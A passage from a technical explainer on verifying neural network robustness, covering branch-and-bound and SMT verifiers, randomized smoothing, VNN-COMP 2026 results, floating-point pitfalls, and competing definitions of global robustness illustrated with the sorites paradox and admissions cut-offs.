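Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier computes a lower bound on the score for the whole neighbourhood. If the bound is not positive, the verifier picks a unit that could be either active or inactive, splits the problem into one case for each state, and bounds each case separately. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again. Units that stay active or inactive throughout the neighbourhood never need splitting, and small neighbourhoods have more of these units, so they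 are easier to verify than large ones.

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear relaxation. It adjusts the slopes of the relaxation's lines (the α in its name) to raise the lower bound, and it includes the conditions from each split in the calculation (the β). It does these calculations quickly by running them on graphics processors.

A mixed-integer program expresses the same choice with a variable p that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a unit with total z, output a and range l to u, the constraints are

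$$a \ge 0, \quad a \ge z, \quad a \le u\,p, \quad a \le z - l\,(1 - p), \quad p \in \{0, 1\}$$

Setting p = 1 forces a = z, and setting p = 0 forces a = 0. If the solver lets p take fractional values, the constraints reduce to the straight-line bound above. A mixed-integer solver therefore alternates between relaxing and splitting, much as it does for tree ensembles.

Other verifiers use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a family of methods for finding values that meet a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The verifier searches for an input within ε that gets a different label. Any solution is a counterexample, and proving that none exists proves local robustness. Reluplex, the tool Katz and colleagues built, first solves only the linear part, without the ReLU conditions. The bounds it derives along the way often show that a unit must be active or must be inactive, which leaves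 fewer cases to split. NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, adds clause learning, which records combinations of active and inactive units that lead to a contradiction so that the tool doesn't explore them again.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, like the search for label changes in tree ensembles, and a translation of 3-SAT again shows why.

Each variable gets an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "A or not B or C" is false only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, so its penalty can be max(0, b − a − c). This is 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. To rule out fractions, each variable also gets a penalty of max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

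If some assignment makes every clause true, the total penalty there is 0. If no assignment does, the total is at least 1 everywhere, because moving an input away from 0 or 1 raises that variable's own penalty by at least as much as it lowers a false clause's penalty.

Suppose the network outputs "yes" when the total penalty is below 0.5 and "no" otherwise. It outputs "no" at the point where every input is 0.5, and all the allowed inputs lie within 0.5 of that point in L∞. The label can change within that distance if and only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

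The competition uses 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems in a similar way, and half of the problems have a solution. The networks' designer knows the right answers in advance, so they are a good test for bugs in verifiers. Four tools solved all 100, even though the problems have up to 100 variables. As with tree ensembles, verification can be hard in the worst case without being hard for every network.

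### What "verified", "counterexample" and "timeout" mean

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish complete verifiers, which always determine whether a neighbourhood is robust given enough time, from incomplete ones, which are faster but may fail to prove that a robust neighbourhood is robust. In practice, even a complete verifier has a time limit, so it can return three kinds of result.

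"Verified" means every input within ε gets the same label, assuming the verifier has no bugs and its arithmetic is sound. The shared label may still be wrong. "Counterexample" means the verifier has found a specific input with a different label, which anyone can check, although the input may not matter in practice. "Timeout" means the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample before the time limit, which is not even weak evidence for either.

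Timeouts can leave a comparison between two models inconclusive. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. For each model, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The table's last column adds the timeouts to the proved cases, which gives the highest share of images that the model could classify both correctly and robustly.

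| Images and ε (L∞) | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | Timeout | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
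| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

At 2/255, the true figure could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide one. These ranges overlap, as do those for the other two pairs, so the results don't establish which network is more robust in any of the three comparisons. The wide network's lower minimum may only mean that it is harder to verify.

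### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses only the labels a network outputs, so it can handle networks too large for the methods above. It builds a new classifier that makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, runs the network on the copies and outputs the most common label.

Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then keeps its label within an L2 distance of

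$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If we know only p_A, we can set p_B to 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The same formula gave the distance to a flat boundary from the error rate in noise, but that distance was reliable only if the network's boundary was roughly flat. Here, R is a lower bound for any network because a flat boundary is the worst case. For a given p_A, no other boundary shape lets the top label lose its majority after a shorter move. The guarantee is possible because it applies to the smoothed classifier, whose boundary can differ from the original network's.

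At the origin, with σ = 0.25, the two-unit network keeps its original label on 99.5% of noisy copies, and the certified radius is 0.65 in L2. A change of ε in both features has an L2 length of ε√2, so this radius guarantees the label for changes of up to 0.46 in L∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the same L2 radius guarantees only 0.012 in L∞, or about three of the 255 brightness steps.

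The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody knows p_A exactly. A tester estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If all n noisy copies get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence

$$p_A \ge 0.001^{1/n}$$

For n = 1,000 this limit is 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62 when σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies that all get the same label, the radius rises only to 0.95. A tester who certifies 10,000 images at this confidence level should allow for about ten radii that are too large. Each use of the classifier also requires a vote, and a finite sample can give the wrong label when the vote is close.

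Choosing a larger σ can give a larger radius, but only if the network can still recognise the noisier inputs.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Much of the early work on exact verification used ACAS Xu, the prototype collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues tested. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Checking every combination of active and inactive units in one network would require solving about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear problems.

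Reluplex's running time can depend heavily on the tolerance for changes in the scores. For the slowest of the five inputs in the trial, it found a violation in five seconds with a tolerance of 0.01 and in about two hours with 0.02. With 0.03 there was no violation, and proving this took almost 11 hours on one machine, or two and a half hours on five.

At the time, Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. For global robustness, both inputs can vary, so the solver needs two copies of the network. The inputs also range over a much larger region, so more units could be either active or inactive.

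Exact verification has since become much faster. VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, tests verifiers on the same problems with fixed time limits. Its ACAS Xu benchmark applies ten properties to the 45 networks, giving 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues note that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Newer hardware explains part of the improvement, but splitting still matters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, solved only 92.

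The competition has also grown, from 16 regular-track benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the track's 3,373 problems, or 94%. One benchmark of small text classifiers raises this average, because it contains 1,080 of the problems and α,β-CROWN solved them all. The table gives its results on some of the other benchmarks.

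| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one of 150,528 input values to change. The vision transformers are tiny by current standards, but they use more complicated functions than ReLU, and every input value may change by up to 1/255. The traffic-sign networks round many internal values to 1 or −1, and no tool in the competition proved any of them robust.

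The unsolved shares for CIFAR-100 and the transformers overstate the difficulty of ordinary images, because the benchmark designers removed images that a simple relaxation could verify. For the transformers, they also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample.

### When verifiers are wrong

The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the regular track, counting penalties for missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, received one penalty, and Agate received 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

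Running the network exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof is much harder to catch because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and rely on another tool to find a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported verifying all 200 problems, while the next best tool verified 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a mistaken proof was unlikely to be exposed. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its transformer results may still be correct, but they need an independent check.

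Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, took second place. It received no penalties, but a check of its proofs would be stronger evidence that its results are correct. Ladner and colleagues name such checks as a longer-term goal. Verifiers would have to output a proof that separate software could examine, so users would no longer have to trust a large and complicated verifier.

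### From one input to a whole test set

Even if a verifier returns only yes or no for a fixed ε, we can narrow down the distance to the boundary by binary search. In the two-unit example, we have a proof at 0.25 and a counterexample at 0.6. The verifier finds a proof at the midpoint, 0.425, and a counterexample at the next midpoint, 0.5125, so the distance is between 0.425 and 0.5125.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, use a parallel version of this search. It tests several values of ε at once and stops runs whose answers follow from a finished one. A proof at one ε also holds for every smaller value, and a counterexample at one ε is also a counterexample for every larger value. Timeouts leave a wider gap between the largest ε with a proof and the smallest ε with a counterexample.

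Repeating the search for many inputs gives a robustness distribution, which contains more information than the share of inputs that are robust at a single ε. Two networks might both be robust on 80% of images at ε = 0.01, even if the nearest boundary is just beyond 0.01 for most images in one network and much further away for most images in the other.

Bosman and colleagues measured the distribution of images' distances from the decision boundary for 12 fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. For 11 of them, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long upper tail, so the average distance is larger than the typical image's distance. They found no statistically significant difference between training and test images. An image far from the boundary in one network was usually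 far from it in others too, but there were exceptions, so an image's fragility also depends on the network.

The log-normal pattern was much less common among adversarially trained networks. For some networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs or traffic signs, verification took too long to give precise distributions. Bosman and colleagues say that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters.

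Verifying similar inputs together can save some of this time. BaVerLy, a tool by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, combines the neighbourhoods of several images with the same label. It analyses each neighbourhood separately through the early layers and merges them at an intermediate layer, where images of the same class tend to be more alike. Merging them at the input works badly, because even the closest pair of test digits is 0.33 apart in L∞, and a region that covers both includes too many irrelevant images.

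If the joint proof succeeds, every neighbourhood in the group is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies one neighbourhood that may not be robust, and BaVerLy checks it separately before continuing with the rest. On digit and CIFAR-10 networks, this was on average 2.3 times, and at most 4.1 times, as fast as checking the images one at a time. This makes verifying a large test set more practical, but the time required can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

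### Proofs about exact numbers and programs that round

Most verifiers prove a statement about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that approves every score above 0.6 would approve the first result and reject the second.

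The same network can give identical inputs different labels because of rounding. Processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the split can depend on the hardware or on how many inputs the program handles in one batch. Different splits can round differently, and the label can change if the gap between the two highest scores is smaller than the resulting difference.

Low-precision arithmetic makes rounding more likely to affect the label. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. Class scores of 10.01 and 10.02 both round to 10, so the label depends on how the program breaks ties. How often this happens in use depends on how many inputs have such a small gap between their top scores. The score gap is the right quantity to examine here because rounding acts on the scores directly.

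Rounding can also invalidate a proof. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes "false certificates", where a verifier declares an input robust but the running network gives a nearby input another label. The verifier also rounds, so a sound certificate must allow for rounding errors in both programs. The paper's certifier does this for Lipschitz bounds, and the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified falls only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that the problem is general, because bounding a network's exact output does not bound the deployed program's output. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to networks designed to exploit the difference.

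The competition's organisers faced the same difficulty when they checked counterexamples. Suppose two tools examine the two-unit network at ε = 0.49999. The lowest exact score is 0.00002, so the first tool correctly reports that the label cannot change. The second might still offer (0.49999, −0.49999) as a counterexample, because the score there is so close to zero. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, under which both tools could count as right.

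In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet its limits exactly, and the organisers computed the output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that missed the required output by no more than 0.0001 still earned full points, but it did not count against a tool that had proved the opposite. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the results reproducible, but that the answer in borderline cases may still depend on the implementation.

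A verifier can protect a proof against rounding error by requiring a positive margin. If rounding can change the score by at most 0.001, the verifier should prove that the exact score stays above 0.001, not just above zero. For the two-unit network, this reduces the certified radius only from 0.5 to 0.4995. Establishing the 0.001 limit is the hard part, because it has to hold for every order of operations that the deployed hardware might use. Szász and colleagues argue that such guarantees take significantly more computation than proofs about exact numbers.

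## Where labels have to change between similar inputs

A verifier can prove that a model's label stays the same around one input, but not around every input unless the model gives them all the same label.

Suppose a model correctly labels two 8-bit greyscale pictures, one of a clear 1 and one of a clear 7. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255. If every pixel that doesn't yet match the 7 moves one level closer at each step, the 1 becomes the 7 in at most 255 steps. The model labels the first and last pictures differently, so its label must change in at least one of these steps, even though none of them changes any pixel by more than one level.

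This holds for any model that uses both labels. Better training can only move the change to another step. A binary search along the chain takes at most eight checks to find a step where the label changes.

The general statement replaces the pictures with any input space. Suppose that a chain of inputs joins any a to any b, with each step no longer than ε:

$$a = x_0,\; x_1,\; \dots,\; x_n = b, \qquad \|x_{i+1} - x_i\| \le \varepsilon$$

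In a connected space, meaning one that is all in one piece, any two inputs a and b can be joined by a chain of inputs, each within ε of the next, for every ε above zero. If a classifier gives the same label to any two inputs within ε of each other, then every input in the chain has the same label, including a and b. Since a and b could be any inputs, the classifier gives every input the same label.

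A classifier with two labels can therefore pass only if the input space splits into parts more than ε apart. Yes-or-no features can split it this way. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier methods that compare people only if they match on every categorical feature, so the label may change only when a category does. This doesn't help with images or incomes, which have no such gaps.

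### The sorites paradox

The chain is also a problem for the argument that indistinguishable inputs should have the same label. If nobody can see a one-level change, every neighbouring pair in the chain is indistinguishable. Applying the argument to each pair in turn then gives the clear 1 and the clear 7 the same correct label.

This is a version of the sorites paradox. *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff, 1997) uses the example of a man who weighs 100 pounds. He is thin, and a thin man who gains an ounce is still thin, so he would still be thin after gaining 400 pounds. Philosophers call the second premise "tolerance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, neighbours in such a series can be either slightly different or impossible to tell apart, so a chain of pictures in which each is indistinguishable from the next qualifies.

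A person may be unable to tell A from B or B from C, but still be able to tell A from C, so indistinguishability is not transitive. Having the same label is transitive, so if every indistinguishable pair had the same label, all the inputs in a chain of such pairs would have the same label, including A and C.

Premise 2, that the correct label is the one a competent person would give, fails for borderline pictures. Pictures near the middle of the chain, like the blurred animal that could be a dog or a wolf, have no single label that a competent person would give. Step 3, that the two pictures have the same correct label, therefore does not follow, even though premise 1 is true and people cannot tell any two neighboring pictures in the chain apart. Near the ends of the chain, people agree on the label and the argument still works.

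Some philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On that view, every picture in the chain has one correct label, and somewhere in the chain two indistinguishable neighbours have different labels. Premise 2 still fails, because people's judgements cannot track a boundary they cannot detect.

Graff notes that theorists agree in rejecting tolerance, but that this does not by itself solve the paradox. A verifier needs some way to avoid treating borderline inputs as clear ones, though it doesn't need a full solution to the paradox.

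### An admissions cut-off

A college that admits everyone with at least 70 marks out of 100 refuses an applicant with 69. If it had to make the same decision for any two applicants within one mark of each other, it would have to admit everyone or no one.

Here premise 1 fails instead. The marks 69 and 70 are near-identical for ε = 1, but anyone can tell them apart, and the college's rule gives each a definite correct label.

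*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists three conditions that a robustness check might impose on an altered input x′. The check could require the model's label for x′ to match the correct label of x′, the correct label of the original input x, or the model's label for x. Local robustness uses the third condition. If x is 70 marks and x′ is 69, a model that follows the college's rule perfectly labels them differently, so it meets the first condition and fails the other two.

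A workable requirement has to let the label change somewhere. Researchers have several ways to allow this, and each has a cost.

### Checking only around chosen inputs

The simplest repair is to require consistency only around a chosen set of inputs S, such as a test set:

$$\forall x \in S,\; \forall x': \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x)$$

This is local robustness at each input in S. The boundary can run anywhere outside these neighbourhoods, as long as they leave room for it. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove that two inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart for a model to be locally robust at both. Otherwise the point halfway between them would be within ε of both, and the model would have to give it both labels.

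The drawback is that the guarantee covers very few inputs. A newly written digit will almost certainly be more than ε from every image in the test set, so the proofs do not apply to it.

Li and colleagues replace the fixed set with a probability distribution over meaningful inputs and estimate how often a random input has violations nearby. They propose generating the inputs with a probabilistic program that builds random examples of a given class. They want these examples to stay well away from the true boundaries between classes. This method covers inputs that nobody has collected, but the guarantee is statistical and depends on the program. If the program never generates an oddly written 7, for example, the check won't test one.

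### Similar scores instead of identical labels

Katz and colleagues proposed comparing scores. Within an input region D, nearby inputs must have similar scores for every class k:

$$\forall x, x' \in D: \quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f_k(x) - f_k(x')| < \eta$$

The scores can then shift gradually along the chain, and the label can change where two of them cross.

The tolerance η can't be arbitrarily small. Suppose the score for "1" is a probability that falls from 0.99 at one end of the chain to 0.01 at the other. With ε = 8/255, the chain needs at most 32 steps, so at least one step must lower the score by at least 0.98/32 ≈ 0.0306. No model with those scores at the ends can therefore meet a tolerance of 0.03.

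The requirement also depends on the scale of the scores, since dividing raw scores by 10 makes every difference ten times smaller. And it doesn't limit where the label changes, so a model can meet the requirement even if its boundary runs through the middle of the clear 7s, as long as its scores change slowly there.

Like any check of global robustness, this one compares two runs of the network, and bounding each run separately ignores how close their inputs are. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both features between 0 and 1. Its output ranges from 0 to 1 in each run, so subtracting the ranges only bounds the difference by 1. But if each feature differs by at most 0.01 between the runs, the outputs differ by at most 0.02.

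Newer verifiers therefore track the difference between the two runs at each unit. The tool in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* also splits the problem by whether this difference is positive or negative. It solved more of 817 test problems, and ran faster, than tools that split on whether a unit is active in one run, but it is still incomplete.

### Consistency where the model is confident

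Athavale and colleagues require consistency only around inputs where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold τ:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{y}(x) = \hat{y}(x')$$

The model may change its label, but its confidence has to fall to τ or below before the boundary comes within ε.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a later, two-sided version of the rule, which applies only if the model is confident about both inputs. Suppose a model labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. With τ = 0.8, this breaks the one-sided rule but not the two-sided one. The two-sided rule makes sense if the system rejects all answers below 80% confidence or sends them to a person, but if the system acts on the 60% answer, the rule misses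 a mistake that matters.

A model can satisfy both rules trivially if its confidence never exceeds τ. Temperature scaling can bring every confidence below τ without moving the decision boundary. A proof that a model satisfies them therefore means little unless we also know how many real inputs receive confidence above τ.

In their 2024 experiments, Athavale and colleagues proved the one-sided rule for a network that rates German loan applicants as good or bad risks, for thresholds above 0.75 and even for large ε. But the network was 71% accurate, only slightly better than always answering "good", since 70% of the applicants in this dataset are good risks. For two-class networks that predict income and bar-exam results, they report proofs for thresholds above 0.5. A two-class model's confidence falls to 0.5 only at an exact tie, so a proof at 0.5 itself would mean that, apart from ties, the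 network never changes its label on any connected part of its input space. A useful model can satisfy the rule at slightly higher thresholds, but with a large ε it must have a wide band of inputs where it is barely confident.

The same rule can test fairness if two people count as close when they differ in an attribute such as ethnicity but are similar in everything else. A network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, failed this test at a confidence threshold of 0.99 and passed at 0.999.

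The 2026 tool, TwoSafe, can handle networks with up to 500 ReLU units, compared with 15 for the earlier method. Some of its results are below, with each run limited to two hours.

| Network | ReLU units | ε (L∞) | τ | One-sided rule | Two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proved, 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Proved, 6,914 s |
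| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proved, 11 s |

In the fourth row, the two-sided counterexample also breaks the one-sided rule, so that rule fails there even though the one-sided run did not finish. The values of ε are small. For example, the activity-recognition network's features run from −1 to 1, so 0.01 is half a percent of their range. The ACAS Xu proofs also cover only part of that system's input space.

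### Abstaining between the regions

Leino and colleagues add an extra output, ⊥, which means that the model declines to answer. Two inputs within ε of each other may not receive different answers, but either may receive ⊥:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{y}(x) = \hat{y}(x') \;\text{ or }\; \hat{y}(x) = \bot \;\text{ or }\; \hat{y}(x') = \bot$$

To decide when to abstain, the model computes a score for ⊥. If yᵢ is the score for class i, j is the class with the highest score, and Kᵢ is a Lipschitz constant for class i's score, then

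$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,\{\, y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon \,\}$$

The score for ⊥, the option to abstain, allows for the most the winner's score could fall and each rival's could rise within distance ε of the input. If a rival could overtake the winner, the model abstains. Suppose "7" scores 5, "1" scores 3, and both Lipschitz constants are 2. With ε = 0.4, the score for ⊥ is 3 + (2 + 2) × 0.4 = 4.6, which is below 5, so the model answers "7". With ε = 0.6, it is 5.4, which is above 5, so the model abstains.

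By the same halfway-point argument, the model satisfies the requirement at ε if it rules out label changes within ε/2 of each input it answers.

A model that always abstains would also pass. Leino and colleagues discourage this by treating abstention (⊥) as a wrong answer on all the training data. On handwritten digits, with an L2 radius of 1.58 (equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.056), their network gave a correct and certified answer for 63% of images and abstained or was wrong on the rest.

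A tree ensemble's scores change in jumps, so they have no Lipschitz constants. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues instead find a part of the input space where they can prove that an attack cannot change the ensemble's label. The ensemble outputs a label there and abstains everywhere else. The same construction works for any classifier with a suitable stability analysis.

A model that can abstain still changes its output abruptly. Somewhere in the chain, a one-level change turns "1" into ⊥, and somewhere else it turns ⊥ into "7". Abstaining helps only if it leads to something safer than a wrong answer. If the college interviewed everyone with between 67 and 72 marks, one mark would no longer separate admission from refusal, but it would still separate an interview from a refusal. A driving system that has to brake or keep going may have no safe way to abstain.

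### Sets of acceptable labels

The remaining repair changes the standard of correctness. Let A(x) be the set of labels that competent people accept for x. The model is right if

$$\hat{y}(x) \in A(x)$$

The set of acceptable labels is {1} for a clear 1, {7} for a clear 7, and {1, 7} for an ambiguous digit. The model can change from "1" to "7" anywhere in the ambiguous stretch of the chain and still label every picture correctly. A label change is an error only if at least one of the two labels is outside the set for its picture.

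This fits borderline cases well, but someone has to collect the sets. The tester loses the main advantage of consistency checks, which is that they need no labels.

The sets of acceptable labels also have boundaries. If testers accept any label that at least 10% of people choose, somewhere in the chain the share who choose "7" reaches 10% and the set changes from {1} to {1, 7}. The model can still answer "1" on both sides of this boundary, so it is less of a problem than a direct change from {1} to {7}, which would require the model to change its label at exactly that step.

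### One borderline digit

Suppose half of all readers see a digit x as a 1 and half see it as a 7. Brightening its top stroke by one level gives x′. A model that chooses between these two labels gives x the label "1" with 52% confidence and x′ the label "7" with 51%.

For comparison, z is a clear 7 that the model labels "7" with 97% confidence. Its copy z′ differs by one brightness level, and the model labels it "1" with 95% confidence. In both cases, ε is one brightness level.

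| Requirement | Borderline pair, x and x′ | Clear pair, z and z′ |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for every near-identical pair | Violation | Violation |
| Consistency around chosen inputs | Violation if x or x′ is chosen | Violation if z or z′ is chosen |
| Similar scores, η = 0.05 | Passes, scores differ by 0.03 | Violation, scores differ by 0.92 |
| Consistency where confident, τ = 0.8 | Passes, neither is confident | Violation of both versions |
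| Abstaining | Model abstains on both | Model abstains on both |
| Acceptable labels | Passes, both labels accepted | Violation, only "7" accepted |

The requirements based on scores, confidence and acceptable labels distinguish the harmless change from the error. Checking chosen inputs does not distinguish them, so a test set with many ambiguous digits can make a good model look fragile. The abstaining model avoids a wrong answer on the clear 7, but it also fails to read a digit that any person could read.

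The result for the borderline pair depends on the model having low confidence in both labels. If the model had labeled x "1" and x′ "7", each with 95% confidence, the pair would violate the score and confidence requirements. Both labels would still be acceptable, and the violation would be due to the model's overconfidence.

### Whether real classes are far enough apart

A model has to change its label somewhere, but the change need not happen close to any real input. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* defines classes as r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. If they are, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is both accurate and robust.

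An input in a class is at distance 0 from that class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. Leino and colleagues' midpoint result shows that a smaller gap would not be enough.

The paper measured the gaps in four image collections. The table gives the smallest L∞ distance between two images with different labels.

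| Dataset | Typical ε in attacks | Between training images | Between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every gap between images with different labels is more than 2ε, excluding a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. *OCCAM* (2024) also found that images from different classes in the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset are typically some distance apart, even after networks convert them into features.

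These gaps make it hard to blame the data for fragile image classifiers, but they do not make a robust classifier easy to find. The classifier in the proof requires every possible member of each class, while a real one has only a sample. Copying the label of the nearest training image does not reproduce the proof's classifier because, as *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out, an image can be closer to one from another class than to any from its own. One very different pixel is also enough to make an L∞ distance large, so even two photographs of the same cat can be far apart.

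The way people build datasets also helps keep the classes apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges that some dogs may look like cats, but notes that such pictures mostly do not appear in standard datasets. A digit reader in a post office still has to handle ambiguous 7s, because nobody selects its inputs.

Classes in tabular data can be much less cleanly separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that five contained examples with very similar features but different labels. In the worst case, separating the classes would require removing almost a third of the examples. The required separation r was as small as 0.00001, so even the datasets that met it may not allow a useful ε. If two people have identical entries but different labels, no classifier can label both correctly.

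### Resilience

Even with well-separated classes, the result of a robustness test depends on which inputs are in the test set. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree and two slightly different sets of ten test inputs. The tree is 90% accurate on both sets, but it stays correct under attack on 70% of the first and only 40% of the second, because more inputs in the second set are close to the boundary. They constructed this example to make the point, so it does not show how large the effect usually is.

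They propose a stricter measure called resilience. Let N(x) be a neighbourhood of inputs that a tester might have collected instead of x. A model is resilient at x if it labels x correctly and no attack can change its label at x or at any other input in N(x). In the example, resilience is 40% on both test sets.

If the attacks and the neighbourhood are measured in the same norm, resilience is robustness with a larger radius, because resisting changes of up to ε from every input within ν of x is the same as resisting changes of up to ε + ν from x. Resilience is a different requirement when the norms differ. In the example, attacks have a limited L1 size and the neighbourhood is an L∞ ball, so an attacker can change one feature a lot, while ordinary variation changes every feature a little.

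Unlike the requirement with ⊥, resilience can be measured on an existing model that always answers. But it doesn't measure how the model behaves on inputs far from the test set, and nobody knows the correct labels inside N(x). If the college's neighbourhood covers two marks either way, a model that follows its rule perfectly is not resilient for an applicant with 71.

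## Whether verified neighbourhoods match human judgement

A proof of local robustness shows that a model gives the same label to every input within ε of a given input. Only experiments with people can show whether a person would also give all those inputs the same label.

Three separate questions apply to an altered image: whether people can see the change, whether it changes the label they give, and whether it changes the label the model gives. If the model labelled the original correctly, the answers combine as follows.

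| People's response | Model changes its label | Model keeps its label |
|---|---|---|
| See no difference | Model is wrong | Model is right |
| See a difference but keep their label | Model is wrong | Model is right |
| See a difference and change their label | Model may be right | Model is wrong |

A verifier checks only whether the model's label can change, so its results match human judgement in the first two rows but not in the third.

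### Which changes people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how large a change to an image has to be before people see it. They recruited 68 people online and kept the results of the 42 who passed every attention check. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, with colour values from 0 to 255. They pressed a key to strengthen a change one step at a time and stopped when they could just see a difference. The changes followed ten patterns, including scattered dots, a rectangle in the middle, the whole picture and the output of two adversarial attacks.

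If a norm matched perception, the just-noticeable change to a photograph would have the same size in that norm for every pattern. The median sizes differed widely between patterns.

| Norm | Photograph | Noticed at a small size | Noticed only at a larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | Scattered dots, 8,928 | Attack pattern, 1,068,581 |
| L2 | Macaw | Attack pattern, 1,049 | Whole picture, 4,402 |
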